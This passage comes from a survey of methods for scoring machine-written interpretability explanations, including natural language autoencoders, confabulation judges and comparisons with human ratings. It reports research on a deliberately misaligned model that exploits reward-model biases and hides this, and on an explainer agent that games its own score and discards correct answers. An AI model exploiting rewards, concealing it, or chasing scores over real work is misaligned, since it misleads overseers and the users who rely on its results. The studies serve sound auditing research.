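| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 / 0.15 | 0.00 / 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 / 0.30 | 0.00 / 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Colored objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.02 / 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 / −0.09 | −0.09 / −0.08 | 0.38 |

Random groupings score below zero because $b$ uses whichever other group is nearest, and with several other groups, one is usually nearer than the head's own. Scores around zero are therefore better than chance. The experts did not use this measure, yet their groupings score higher than the random ones on every task, which is some evidence that the measure detects real structure. But even the best expert score is only 0.21, so the heads don't fall into sharply separate groups.

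On three tasks, the best machine grouping scored higher than the experts' grouping. These machine groupings may describe the circuits better, or they may be the ones that scored highest by chance among many runs. Chance could explain the result on the acronym task, for instance, because the agent's scores varied widely around an average of −0.02 and there are only eight heads to group.

The last column shows whether groupings with better silhouettes also agreed more with the experts, measured by Kendall's rank correlation, which compares groupings two at a time. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.74 means that the two measures put about 87 percent of pairs in the same order, and 0.03 means about 52 percent, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. The correlations for the other three tasks correspond to between 66 and 75 percent. All the correlations except Pythia's are statistically significant,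 but the groupings came in batches of five based on the same analysis, so they are not fully independent.

The low figure for Pythia could mean that the silhouette fails on that circuit, or that the published groups are partly wrong. The circuit includes head 2.6, whose label as a "previous token head" looked doubtful on general text. The scores alone can't show which of these two possibilities is right.

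The distance also has weaknesses. If two heads hardly affect the output, exchanging them changes little, so they look interchangeable even if they do different things. Two heads in different layers can do the same job and still be hard to exchange, because each was trained on activations at its own depth. The results also hold only for the task tested, and some heads, such as 9.9, take part in more than one. Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept. It may be most useful for choosing among several runs of the same system when there is no published answer to compare them with.

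The test grades only the grouping, not the descriptions. If an explainer correctly put the name movers together but described them as heads that detect punctuation, the silhouette would be the same. The boxes task is close to a real example. Its expert grouping has the second-highest expert score in the table, although most of the 40 heads labeled "value fetchers" did not usually attend most to the value they are supposed to fetch.

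## Scoring explanations by reconstructing the activation

The earlier tests need activations from many inputs, so they don't suit a paragraph explaining a single activation, such as the one that predicted "rabbit" at the end of the couplet. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead test whether a second model can rebuild the activation from the text alone. This test needs no human labels because the rebuilt activation is compared with the original.

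### How natural language autoencoders work

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) consists of two language models. The *verbalizer* is the explainer, which receives an activation and writes a text. The *reconstructor* reads the text and produces a list of numbers that should match the activation. Both start as copies of the model under study (the target model), though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation comes from. For an activation $h$ and an explanation $z$, the verbalizer's reward is

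$$r(h, z) = -\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert_2^2$$

where $\text{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructed activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to length 1. If the reconstruction also has length 1, the squared error is 0 when it points in the right direction, 2 when it is at right angles to the activation, and 4 when it points the opposite way.

Training works as follows:

1. Run the target model on ordinary text and record activations from one layer, somewhat past the middle of the network.
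2. Have Claude Opus 4.5 read the text before each recorded position and describe the features that a language model would need to predict what comes next.
3. Train the verbalizer to write these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions. This is the *warm start*.
4. Have the verbalizer write several explanations of each new activation, and compute the reward for each.
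5. Use reinforcement learning to make high-reward explanations more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the warm start.
6. At the same time, train the reconstructor on the new explanations. Repeat from step 4.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure progress by the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 0 for a reconstructor that always guesses the average activation and 1 for perfect reconstruction. The warm start typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8.

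The reward doesn't require the text to be readable or true. In some early runs without a warm start, the verbalizer's text became garbled while the reconstruction kept improving. The warm start and the penalty keep the text in English, but they can't guarantee that it means what it seems to mean.

### Signs that the explanations became more informative

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

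They also tested whether a reader could use the explanations to recover facts that the activation should contain. On five such tests, scores improved during training for NLAs of three Claude models, though some gains were small. For Claude Opus 4.6, for example, accuracy at classifying properties of the text rose from 83 to 86 percent. A model that could read the original text would do well on all five tests, so the scores are useful for comparing NLAs but don't show that NLAs are necessary.

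To test for a causal effect using the couplet, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the explanation, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two reconstructions to Claude's activation at the line break. About half the time, Claude ended the poem with "mouse" or "house" instead. This might only show that adding the word "mouse" to an activation promotes the word "mouse". In a second experiment, Claude was asked for an odd number but was told in its system prompt that even numbers earn a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made Claude give odd numbers more often, even though the edit contained no numbers.

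The most realistic test was an auditing benchmark whose target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic's researchers had deliberately misaligned. The target had been trained on invented documents about biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. It had then learned to exploit those biases and conceal that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because the documents described reward models as favoring chocolate. An auditing agent succeeded if it discovered that the target knew its odd habits exploited biases described in the documents.

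Agents with an NLA could do this without seeing any of the target's training data, and the NLA also helped agents that had all of it. SAEs did not reliably help. But agents that could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, did well without an NLA and no better with one. The verbalizer had also started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its explanations may have come from its own memory of the documents rather than from the activation. An auditor might be happy with either source, but only explanations drawn from the activation would show that the method describes activations correctly.

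### Three judges

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that many claims in the explanations were false, and that the rate stayed roughly flat during training. In this field, a *confabulation* is a claim in an explanation that the source text contradicts or does not support. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured confabulation separately from usefulness. They used one language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, as three judges that saw different things:

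- The *utility* judge sees the explanation but not the source text. It answers questions about the text's topic, tense, language and so on, picks the true continuation from ten candidates, and predicts whether the target model answered, refused or asked for clarification.
- The *source-support* judge sees both. It splits the explanation into separate claims and marks each as supported, contradicted or unsupported, with a quotation as evidence for the first two.
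- The *writing* judge sees only the explanation and counts unclear wording, inconsistencies and repetition.

One source text said that Jonn Hart is the stage name of an artist whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly conveyed that the passage was giving someone's real name, but every name in it was wrong. It gave the name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. A reader could still use the explanation to answer a question about the passage's topic.

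The four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models show the same pattern on a larger scale:

| Target model | Classification accuracy | Continuation accuracy | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of text in such claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

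Accuracy can be high even when confabulation is frequent, because most of the questions are about general properties and the false claims tend to be on the right theme. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, 64 percent of claims about themes were right, compared with 28 percent of claims about named entities and 24 percent of claims about details.

Lek and colleagues also asked the judge harder questions, such as who lent the book when one text says that Alice lent Bob a book and another says that Bob lent Alice a book. They took the probability that the judge gave to the right answer when it read the correct explanation, and divided it by the probability it gave when it read the other text's explanation. The logarithm of this ratio rose from between 0.6 and 1.1 at the warm start to between 1.2 and 2.4 during training, so the explanations became more specific. Most of the increase came from the wrong explanation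 misleading the judge more. The benefit of the right explanation over no explanation also grew, but by less.

To see how confabulation changes during training, Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs on three models using Anthropic's recipe. They combined the rate of confabulated claims and the number of writing defects into an index, which rose along with FVE. The correlations were 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus, a Swiss open model. A rising reconstruction score is therefore not a sign of rising accuracy, though the correlations don't show that better reconstruction causes confabulation, since any two quantities that rise during training will correlate. It is unclear why the confabulation rate stayed flat in Anthropic's own measurements, which used larger models and a different judge.

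### Why the reward can ignore true information

Lek and colleagues show that even a perfect reconstructor can fail to reward a true and informative statement. Suppose an activation has only two numbers and is equally likely to point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). Without an explanation, the reconstructor has to guess a direction $u$ of length 1. Since $H$, the true activation, also has length 1, the expected squared error given an explanation $z$ is

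$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert H - u \rVert^2 \mid z\big] = 2 - 2\,\mu(z) \cdot u$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations that are compatible with the explanation. The best guess points the same way as this average, which gives

$$\text{lowest expected error} = 2 - 2\,\lVert \mu(z) \rVert$$

With no explanation, the four directions average to (0, 0) and the error is 2. If the explanation correctly says "horizontal", it rules out up and down, but right and left also average to (0, 0). The error is therefore still 2, even though the explanation has eliminated half of the possibilities. If the reconstructor instead picks the rightward direction, its error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, which also averages to 2.

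By contrast, the explanation "right or up" also eliminates half of the possibilities, but the remaining candidates average to (0.5, 0.5), which has length about 0.71. The error falls to about 0.59. The reward therefore depends on where the remaining candidates lie as well as on how many the explanation eliminates.

Candidates in a real network will rarely cancel out exactly, but the formula still applies, and a true statement that barely changes the average will add very little to the reconstruction score. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report a possible example in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They trained 12 NLAs on Qwen3-8B and tested them throughout training. Two other scores rose at first and then declined while reconstruction kept improving. One measured how often explanations named a plausible method for a maths problem that Qwen was solving without written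 steps, and the other measured how well they revealed the period in which a book was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details more useful for reconstruction may have displaced this information.

False claims probably appear because the reconstructor learns from whatever the verbalizer writes. If the verbalizer tends to write "Kristopher Ellis" when a text gives an artist's real name, the reconstructor can learn what "Kristopher Ellis" usually indicates, and the verbalizer is then rewarded for writing the false name. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims, removing a true claim hurt reconstruction more on average than removing a false one. Among false claims, removing one on a related theme hurt more than removing an unrelated one. The effects were too noisy for the reconstructor to serve as a reliable check on single claims.

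### Flow-NLA

Lek and colleagues' remedy, *Flow-NLA*, gives the reconstructor an easier job in which partial information is useful. It sees the explanation and a noisy copy of the activation, $x = a h + b\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $a^2 + b^2 = 1$. It then has to work out which part is noise. (In practice, they first rescale the activation.)

In the four-direction example, suppose the true activation points right and the noisy copy lands about halfway between right and up. Without an explanation, the reconstructor has to output something between the two. With the explanation "horizontal", it can rule out up and choose right, so the explanation now reduces the error, which it didn't do before.

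The reward adds up the errors over many levels of noise:

$$R(h, z) = -\frac{1}{2}\int_{-8}^{8} \mathbb{E}_\epsilon \lVert \epsilon - \hat{\epsilon}(x_\lambda, \lambda, z) \rVert^2 \, d\lambda, \qquad \lambda = \log\frac{a^2}{b^2}$$

where $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise. A high $\lambda$ means that the copy is nearly clean, and a low one means that it is mostly noise. With this reward, "horizontal" is worth about $\log 2$ on average, which is exactly the information in halving the number of possibilities.

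Each cell below gives the result for ordinary reconstruction, followed by Flow-NLA:

| Target model | Classification accuracy | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of text in such claims | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.7% / 80.3% | 83.7% / 71.9% | 68.3% / 54.7% | 1.63 / 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.2% / 83.8% | 77.8% / 60.8% | 44.2% / 33.8% | 1.38 / 0.89 |
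| Apertus v1.5 8B | 77.5% / 78.4% | 81.3% / 72.8% | 41.5% / 38.9% | 1.50 / 0.75 |

Flow-NLA confabulated less on all three models and was nearly as useful, though its score for predicting the target's behavior was 2 points lower on Qwen and 4 points lower on Apertus. Most of its claims were still unsupported or contradicted. The new reward is also higher for any text that helps predict the activation, so false claims can still be rewarded.

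Bazzani and Mossing tried a more direct approach, in which Claude Opus 4.8 rewarded true claims about the text and penalized false ones. Doing this briefly at the end of training improved accuracy substantially, but doing it throughout training made the explanations vague. For instance, one that had described an indie music blog became a "music listing involving release or artist context". This approach also gives up some of the appeal of reconstruction, because a judge has to check every explanation against its source.

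### Could the unsupported claims be true of the model?

The source-support judge checks claims against the text, but the explanation is supposed to describe the model. If a model makes an inference, remembers a fact or misreads a sentence, a faithful explanation will include something that the text does not support, such as *rabbit*, which did not appear in the couplet's first line. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore counts a claim as faithful if it is true of the activation and grounded in it, even if the text does not support it.

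Experiments with secret-keeping models support this objection. Researchers train a model to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalizers to 12 of these models, and the explanations contained the secret word at 14 to 27 percent of positions. The secret word differed between models that read the same text, so the verbalizers can't have guessed it from the text alone. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) recovered the word for most such models by explaining the difference between their activations and those of the original model.

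Bazzani and Mossing found a similar effect in an ordinary model. They asked Qwen3-8B for the native language of an essay's author, the age group of a blogger or the period of a book, after removing documents that gave the answer away. They phrased each question in 32 ways, and for almost every phrasing, Qwen was more accurate when it read explanations of its own activations than when it read the document. A claim such as "the writer is Korean" could therefore accurately report what Qwen had picked up even if nothing in the essay supported it.

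So the share of unsupported claims does not measure how often explanations misdescribe the model. Lek and colleagues partly allow for this by excluding predictions about future text and claims about hidden computation from their scores, which leaves mostly claims about what the source says. For example, the explanations replace Jonn Hart's real name with three different wrong names, and Qwen is unlikely to have represented it as all three at once.

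Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, provide stronger evidence that much of the unsupported content doesn't come from the model. They trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B with the same procedure, except that they told Claude to write false descriptions for one NLA's warm start. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims. They call a claim that fits the text "plausible" instead of "true" because they can't check it against the underlying computation.

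| Warm start | FVE before reinforcement learning | FVE after | Plausible claims before | Plausible claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary descriptions | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False descriptions | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended up reconstructing activations almost equally well, but the one with the ordinary warm start made about ten times as many plausible claims. If the false claims described Qwen's internal state, they should not have depended so much on what Claude wrote beforehand. As the title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) suggests, a text can identify an activation without explaining it.

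Training does remove some false content. Zhang and Turner added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every description in another warm start, and it vanished from the explanations within 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. Because the sentence never changed, it took up space without helping to tell activations apart. False claims that vary with the text survive because they can help with this.

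Zhang and Turner suggest that the true parts of an explanation may also account for most of the reconstruction accuracy. Even when told to lie, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each description, which covers the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. These experiments used one small, dated model and a fifth of the usual number of documents, so the exact percentages may not hold for larger models.

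### Do explanations help predict behavior?

Recovering facts about a text is of little use to someone who already has the text. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations help such a reader predict how the model would respond to a different prompt. Its pipeline, CHIVE, first finds strange behavior in ordinary conversations. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short program in which randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 11, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. An investigating agent then edited the prompt to find out why. When it renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

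Karvonen and colleagues turned each experiment into a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behavior occurs. They labeled the claim true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was at most 15. Claude Opus 4.8 read the conversation and the claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also query an NLA, an SAE or an *activation oracle* (a model trained to answer questions about activations) up to five times.

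None of these tools improved the predictions. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the NLA changed the AUC by −0.012, and the confidence interval included zero. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. The explanations usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behavior, but hardly ever connected them. The NLA's explanations described one as causing the other for only 0.6 percent of the claims whose edit changed the behavior.

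This test is demanding because the predictor couldn't intervene on the model, some outcomes may be unpredictable without running the experiment, and a single activation may contain little about what would have happened with another prompt. The test also concerns behavior that arose naturally. In the auditing benchmark and the secret-word experiments, researchers had trained something unusual into the model, so an auditor could look for concepts that didn't belong there. In CHIVE, the cause is an ordinary part of the prompt, so it doesn't stand out.

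Defenders of NLAs could reply that their main use is to suggest hypotheses, which other methods can then test. Karvonen and colleagues took four case studies in which Anthropic had used NLAs this way and gave two older Claude models only a description of the behavior. In at least 60 percent of attempts, one of the model's first three guesses was the cause that the NLA had revealed. Someone who knew the answers had to write the descriptions, which may make the causes look easier to guess than they were. An NLA could still save time when an auditor has thousands of transcripts and doesn't know which ones contain something strange.

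### Examples that the model itself can check

A reconstructor learns alongside the verbalizer, so the two can come to rely on the same false claims. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, avoid this by removing the reconstructor. Their explainer, called a MAEM, receives an activation or any other direction $v$ and writes a passage $x$ that should produce it. The target model, which stays fixed, reads the passage, and the score is

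$$s(v, x) = \max_t \cos\big(v, h_t(x)\big)$$

where $h_t(x)$ is the target's activation at token $t$. Anyone with the target model can verify the score by running the passage through it once.

For example, the MAEM wrote about a brown bear when given an activation from Qwen3.6-27B at the end of an unfinished sentence about a large mammal that rhymes with "chair" and appears on a state flag. The prompt never mentioned a bear. On activations from ordinary text, a single MAEM passage had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 to the target, after subtracting the average activation, compared with 0.60 for the best passage from a search of 10 million tokens.

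The method also works on SAE features. With eight attempts per feature, the MAEM activated 89 percent of 512 features that it had not seen in training. With 64 attempts, it still failed on 6.5 percent. It failed more often on rare features and on those that depend on position, such as features for lists and tables.

However, a passage is only an example of what activates the feature. Running it through the model proves that it does, but someone still has to work out what the passages have in common, and can get this wrong as easily as before. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues had a language model describe SAE features from MAEM passages, the descriptions covered only 38 percent of the activating text in a separate sample, compared with 71 percent for descriptions based on existing text. The descriptions are too narrow because the MAEM's reward favors the strongest match, which makes its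 passages resemble one another. NLAs also did better at naming some things that the model had worked out but not written. On prompts like the one about the bear, NLA explanations named the missing link 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the MAEM's passages.

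## Do automated scores agree with human judgment?

None of the automated scores asks a person anything, so someone has to check that they track what people would say. The check itself is simple:

1. Collect explanations that vary in quality.
2. Have people rate each one.
3. Compute the automated score for the same explanations.
4. Rank the explanations both ways and correlate the ranks.

The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. If there are no ties, it is

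$$\rho_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of explanations and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of explanation $i$. Suppose people rank five explanations A, B, C, D, E, from best to worst, and fuzzing ranks them A, C, B, E, D. Four of them are one place off, so the sum is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

For *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners about how they evaluate machine-written explanations and similar text. One professor described collecting human annotations for a small subset and comparing them with automated scores. The five who worked at large technology companies said they almost always defaulted to automated judges because human annotation takes too long.

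### What a correlation of 0.69 allows

Paulo and colleagues compared automated scores with human ratings for 81 explanations of SAE features. People read each explanation alongside a text and rated it on a four-point scale, from 1 (unrelated to the text) to 4 (describes the activation of the tokens). The study used 700 texts, and each explanation's rating was averaged over at least five of them.

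| Score | Rank correlation with human ratings | Pairs ranked the same way (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 75% |
| Simulation | 0.60 | 71% |
| Detection | 0.59 | 71% |
| Surprisal | 0.34 | 62% |
| Embedding | 0.32 | 61% |

The last column gives an estimate of how often the automated scores and human ratings would rank two randomly chosen explanations in the same order, assuming both are roughly normally distributed. Guessing would give 50 percent.

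With only 81 explanations, the 95 percent confidence interval for fuzzing runs from about 0.55 to 0.79. Fuzzing's lead over simulation and detection could easily be chance, but its lead over surprisal and embedding is probably real. Noise in the ratings also lowers all five figures, so the scores may agree with careful raters somewhat better than this.

A correlation of 0.69 is good enough for comparing averages. Suppose people would rate one explainer's work 0.25 standard deviations above another's. With one explanation from each, the better explainer would get the higher fuzzing score only about 55 percent of the time. With 500 from each, the better explainer would have the higher average more than 99 percent of the time, because most of the errors would cancel. An evaluator can therefore use fuzzing scores to choose between explainers, but shouldn't use them to accept or reject a single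 explanation.

This calculation assumes that the errors don't depend on which explainer wrote the text. If the scorer model handles one explainer's style badly, that explainer's scores will all be too low, and averaging more of them won't correct this.

The wording of the top rating suggests that raters saw only texts on which the feature was active. If so, the ratings mostly measure recall and may not penalize explanations that are too broad. Agreement with such ratings is some evidence that a score is sensible, but a score that also accounts for false positives should differ from them.

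### Agreement about methods

The crowd study of image neurons also lets us compare averages. Before hiring anyone, Oikarinen and colleagues scored the explanation methods using the image-text model SigLIP in place of human raters. The table shows these scores beside the crowd scores from the 2025 version. The crowd columns use a fixed prior, so SigLIP did not contribute to the labels, although it helped choose which images the raters saw.

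| Method | ResNet-50, SigLIP | ResNet-50, crowd | ViT-B-16, SigLIP | ViT-B-16, crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.297 | 0.151 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.150 | 0.185 | 0.123 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.126 | 0.134 | 0.077 |
| DnD | 0.153 | 0.158 | 0.105 | 0.067 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.122 | 0.150 | 0.094 |

Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that the order of the methods "remained stable". The two orders are identical on ViT-B-16, but on ResNet-50 DnD moves from fourth place to second, and the rank correlation is 0.7. The same automated scores have rank correlations of 0.9 for ResNet-50 and 0.6 for ViT-B-16 with the crowd scores in *Beyond Top Activations*, the 2026 version of the study. So the order isn't quite as stable as they suggest, but most of the changes are among methods whose crowd scores are too close to separate. Linear Explanations comes first in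 both the crowd and automated scores, but its automated score on ViT-B-16 is about twice its crowd score, so the sizes of the scores agree much less well than the order.

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar comparison for a different kind of explanation, meant to help a reader predict a language model's answers to yes-or-no questions. Mills and colleagues gave the same questions and explanations to GPT-4 and to ten people, who each worked for 40 hours and together answered 1,848 prompts. Overall, neither GPT-4 nor the people predicted clearly better with any of the four kinds of explanation than without one. The two results agree, but they would also agree if both tests were too insensitive to detect a useful explanation. On questions about hiring decisions, some explanations helped the people but not GPT-4. GPT-4 also predicted better than the people on almost every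 task, so it needed the explanations less. Mills and colleagues conclude that their automated test is more likely to miss a useful explanation than to pass a useless one, and that it should supplement human predictors, not replace them.

OpenAI ran a simpler check in 2023. Atkinson and Feucht describe the worry behind it, that an explanation might work as a code that lets GPT-4 predict a neuron's activations but means nothing to a person. People preferred the explanations with higher simulation scores, so this was probably not happening on a large scale. However, nobody had trained GPT-4 to raise those scores, so it was unlikely to have developed such a code anyway.

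The same studies compared explanations written by people and by models, and the results have changed over time. In 2023 Bills and colleagues found that even GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did. SASC's explanations of features in BERT scored higher than human ones that year, but on SASC's own score. By 2024 EleutherAI found that human and model explanations were similar in quality. In the next comparison, human experts did much worse than models.

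### Experts against the pipeline

Parkhamchuk and Payne (2026) studied explanations of SAE features from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The explanations came from Delphi, the software library that Paulo and colleagues released for writing and scoring explanations. By their criteria, a good explanation covers most of a feature's activations, is one or two sentences long, withstands attempts to disprove it, has clear boundaries, and mentions any clear effect the feature has on the model's output.

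They checked the first 50 features by hand and judged that 19 of Delphi's explanations, or 38 percent, failed at least one of these criteria:

| Failure | Explanations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | A list of tokens missed a pattern involving paragraph breaks. |
| Described inputs when the feature is mainly about outputs | 7 | The feature anticipates a word related to applications. |
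| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings", for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u". |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | An 89-word list of days and times, where 14 words were enough. |

They then built an agent to fix these problems. It could write test sentences, sample weak activations, amplify the feature to see what the model wrote, and score its own drafts. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which also wrote Delphi's explanations and did the scoring. For comparison, interpretability researchers wrote explanations using similar tools on Neuronpedia, trying to meet all five criteria.

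The average scores on 27 features were:

| Explanations by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

On detection, the experts scored 58 percent, the agent 81 and Delphi 85. The summary at the top of the post compares the experts' detection score with the overall averages for the agent and Delphi, which are 82 and 84, but the experts scored well below both in either comparison. They had the best score on only one of the 27 features.

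### The "so far" feature

Delphi's explanation of one feature, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5 percent on detection. The expert's explanation was more exact but scored 59 percent. The expert wrote that the feature activates on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date".

The expert's explanation does not seem to deserve this. Suppose it is correct and the test has equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages. If 95 percent of the activating passages contain "so far" and the rest contain one of the other phrases, Delphi's explanation correctly classifies that 95 percent and all the non-activating passages, so it scores exactly 97.5 percent. A scorer that applied the expert's explanation properly would get 100 percent.

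Even if the expert was wrong about the extra phrases and only "so far" activates the feature, the score should still be close to 100, because "thus far" and "to date" are rare in random text and would cause very few false positives. A score of 59 percent without any false positives would mean the scorer rejected 82 percent of the activating passages, even though most of them presumably contained a phrase that the explanation names.

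So the low score probably reflects how Haiku used the explanation. The explanation's format may have been part of the problem. Under Delphi's published detection prompt, the scorer decides whether passages have "a certain feature of text", such as "male pronouns". "The phrase 'so far'" fits this format well. An explanation that specifies which word in which phrase activates a feature describes the feature's behavior, and the scorer has to work out what that implies for a whole passage. Rewriting the expert's explanation as "the phrases 'so far', 'thus far' and 'to date'" and scoring it again would be an easy way to test this.

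### Bad scoring or messy features

Parkhamchuk and Payne offer two explanations for their results. The first is that the scorer penalizes accurate qualifications. More than 98 percent of a feature's activations are below the strongest ones and look much noisier, so an expert who examines the whole range adds conditions and exceptions that the scorer has trouble applying. The second is that many SAE features have no clean description, which limits how well any method can score.

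The second account fits part of the data. Parkhamchuk and Payne sorted the features by how much of their activation falls on a single token. The best available explanation averaged 91.6 percent over the three scores for features with at least half their activation on one token, but 76.7 percent for those with less than a tenth on any single token. Messy features seem to lower the scores of every method, which might be why the agent couldn't beat Delphi.

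But messy features can't explain why experts scored lower than Delphi on the same features, because the gap didn't shrink on simple ones. Experts averaged 70.0 percent on the five features dominated by one token, and Delphi averaged 89.5. That gap of nearly 20 points is larger than the gap on the five most diffuse features, although both groups are small.

In another case, the low scores are hard to blame on the feature. An expert described one feature as responding to grammatical words used in nonstandard ways. That description held up in manual tests but scored 30.5 percent on detection and 26.5 percent on fuzzing. A useless explanation should score about 50 percent. Scores far below that mean the explanation carried information but the scorer consistently drew the wrong conclusion from it, perhaps because Haiku applied "nonstandard" differently than the expert did.

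A different problem is that detection is the wrong test for a claim about outputs. For the feature that predicts words about applications, the expert's explanation described this effect and scored 55 percent on detection, while Delphi's described the input text and scored 85.5 percent. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15 percent of the features they looked at are of this kind.

The embedding scores are nearly equal, which suggests that the experts' explanations identified the right subject but lost points when Haiku had to apply their details. This evidence is weak because embedding scores had the lowest correlation with human ratings in the earlier study and may barely reflect details.

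Both accounts assume that the experts' explanations were good. Parkhamchuk and Payne say these explanations were better by the five criteria, but the two researchers chose the criteria themselves, and the experts wrote to satisfy them. Some of the experts' explanations may have been too complicated. A fairer test would show people both explanations of each feature, without saying who wrote which, and ask them to predict the feature's activations on new text.

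The sample is small, but the experts' explanations are very unlikely to have won on only one of 27 features by chance. A bigger concern is that the result may not hold elsewhere, because the study covers one layer of one small model and uses a single scorer, Haiku, which also wrote the explanations it preferred. A stronger scorer might handle the experts' qualifications easily. Rescoring the same 27 sets of explanations with a stronger model would show how much of the gap is due to Haiku.

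*Multi-shot AutoInterp* (2026) is more optimistic about messy features, suggesting that some seem impossible to explain only because most studies allow just one attempt. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent made many attempts without improving its scores, but those scores may be unable to detect better explanations.

### Why 0.69 and 58 percent can both be right

One automated score correlates at 0.69 with human ratings, while another puts careful experts 27 points behind a pipeline. Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what the studies compared. Paulo and colleagues correlated scores across explanations of different features. Some features are easier to explain than others, and both people and the scorer tend to give their explanations higher marks. This alone would produce a substantial correlation, even if the scorer could not tell which of two explanations of the *same* feature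 was better.

Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that scores of this kind are hard to separate from how interpretable the feature is. Parkhamchuk and Payne's data show a sign of this, with a correlation of 0.81 across features between the agent's scores and Delphi's. Parkhamchuk and Payne take the correlation as evidence that the agent and Delphi had converged on a similar style, but two quite different explainers would also get correlated scores if some features were easier to explain than others.

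Finding which features in an SAE have good explanations requires scores that agree with human ratings across features, which is roughly what 0.69 measures. To choose the best of several explanations of one feature, an evaluator needs scores that agree with human ratings within that feature. OpenAI's finding that people preferred higher-scoring explanations is probably closer to this second kind of agreement, but the study used older models and simulation scores.

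### What happened when the agent chased the score

Improving an explainer also depends on agreement within features, because it requires repeatedly choosing between explanations of the same unit. Paulo and colleagues suggest using automated scores as feedback for training explainer models. Bills and colleagues had already raised scores by having GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples, then revise its explanations after seeing how the neuron responded to them. This seems a good use of feedback, because the revisions relied on new evidence about the neuron.

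Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent also gathered evidence, and sometimes used it well. Delphi had attributed one feature to the word "on", and the agent correctly found that it responds to nouns related to television. But the agent could also score its own drafts, and this changed how it worked:

- On one feature, it ran five rounds of tests on four hypotheses, then made 45 rephrasings in pursuit of a 2 percent improvement without investigating any further.
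- It rarely used the tool for amplifying a feature, because knowing the feature's effects did not raise its detection or fuzzing scores.
- In several runs it found a correct explanation partway through, kept refining, and finished with a worse one.
- As the researchers revised its instructions, its explanations became more like Delphi's, which was the style that scored well.

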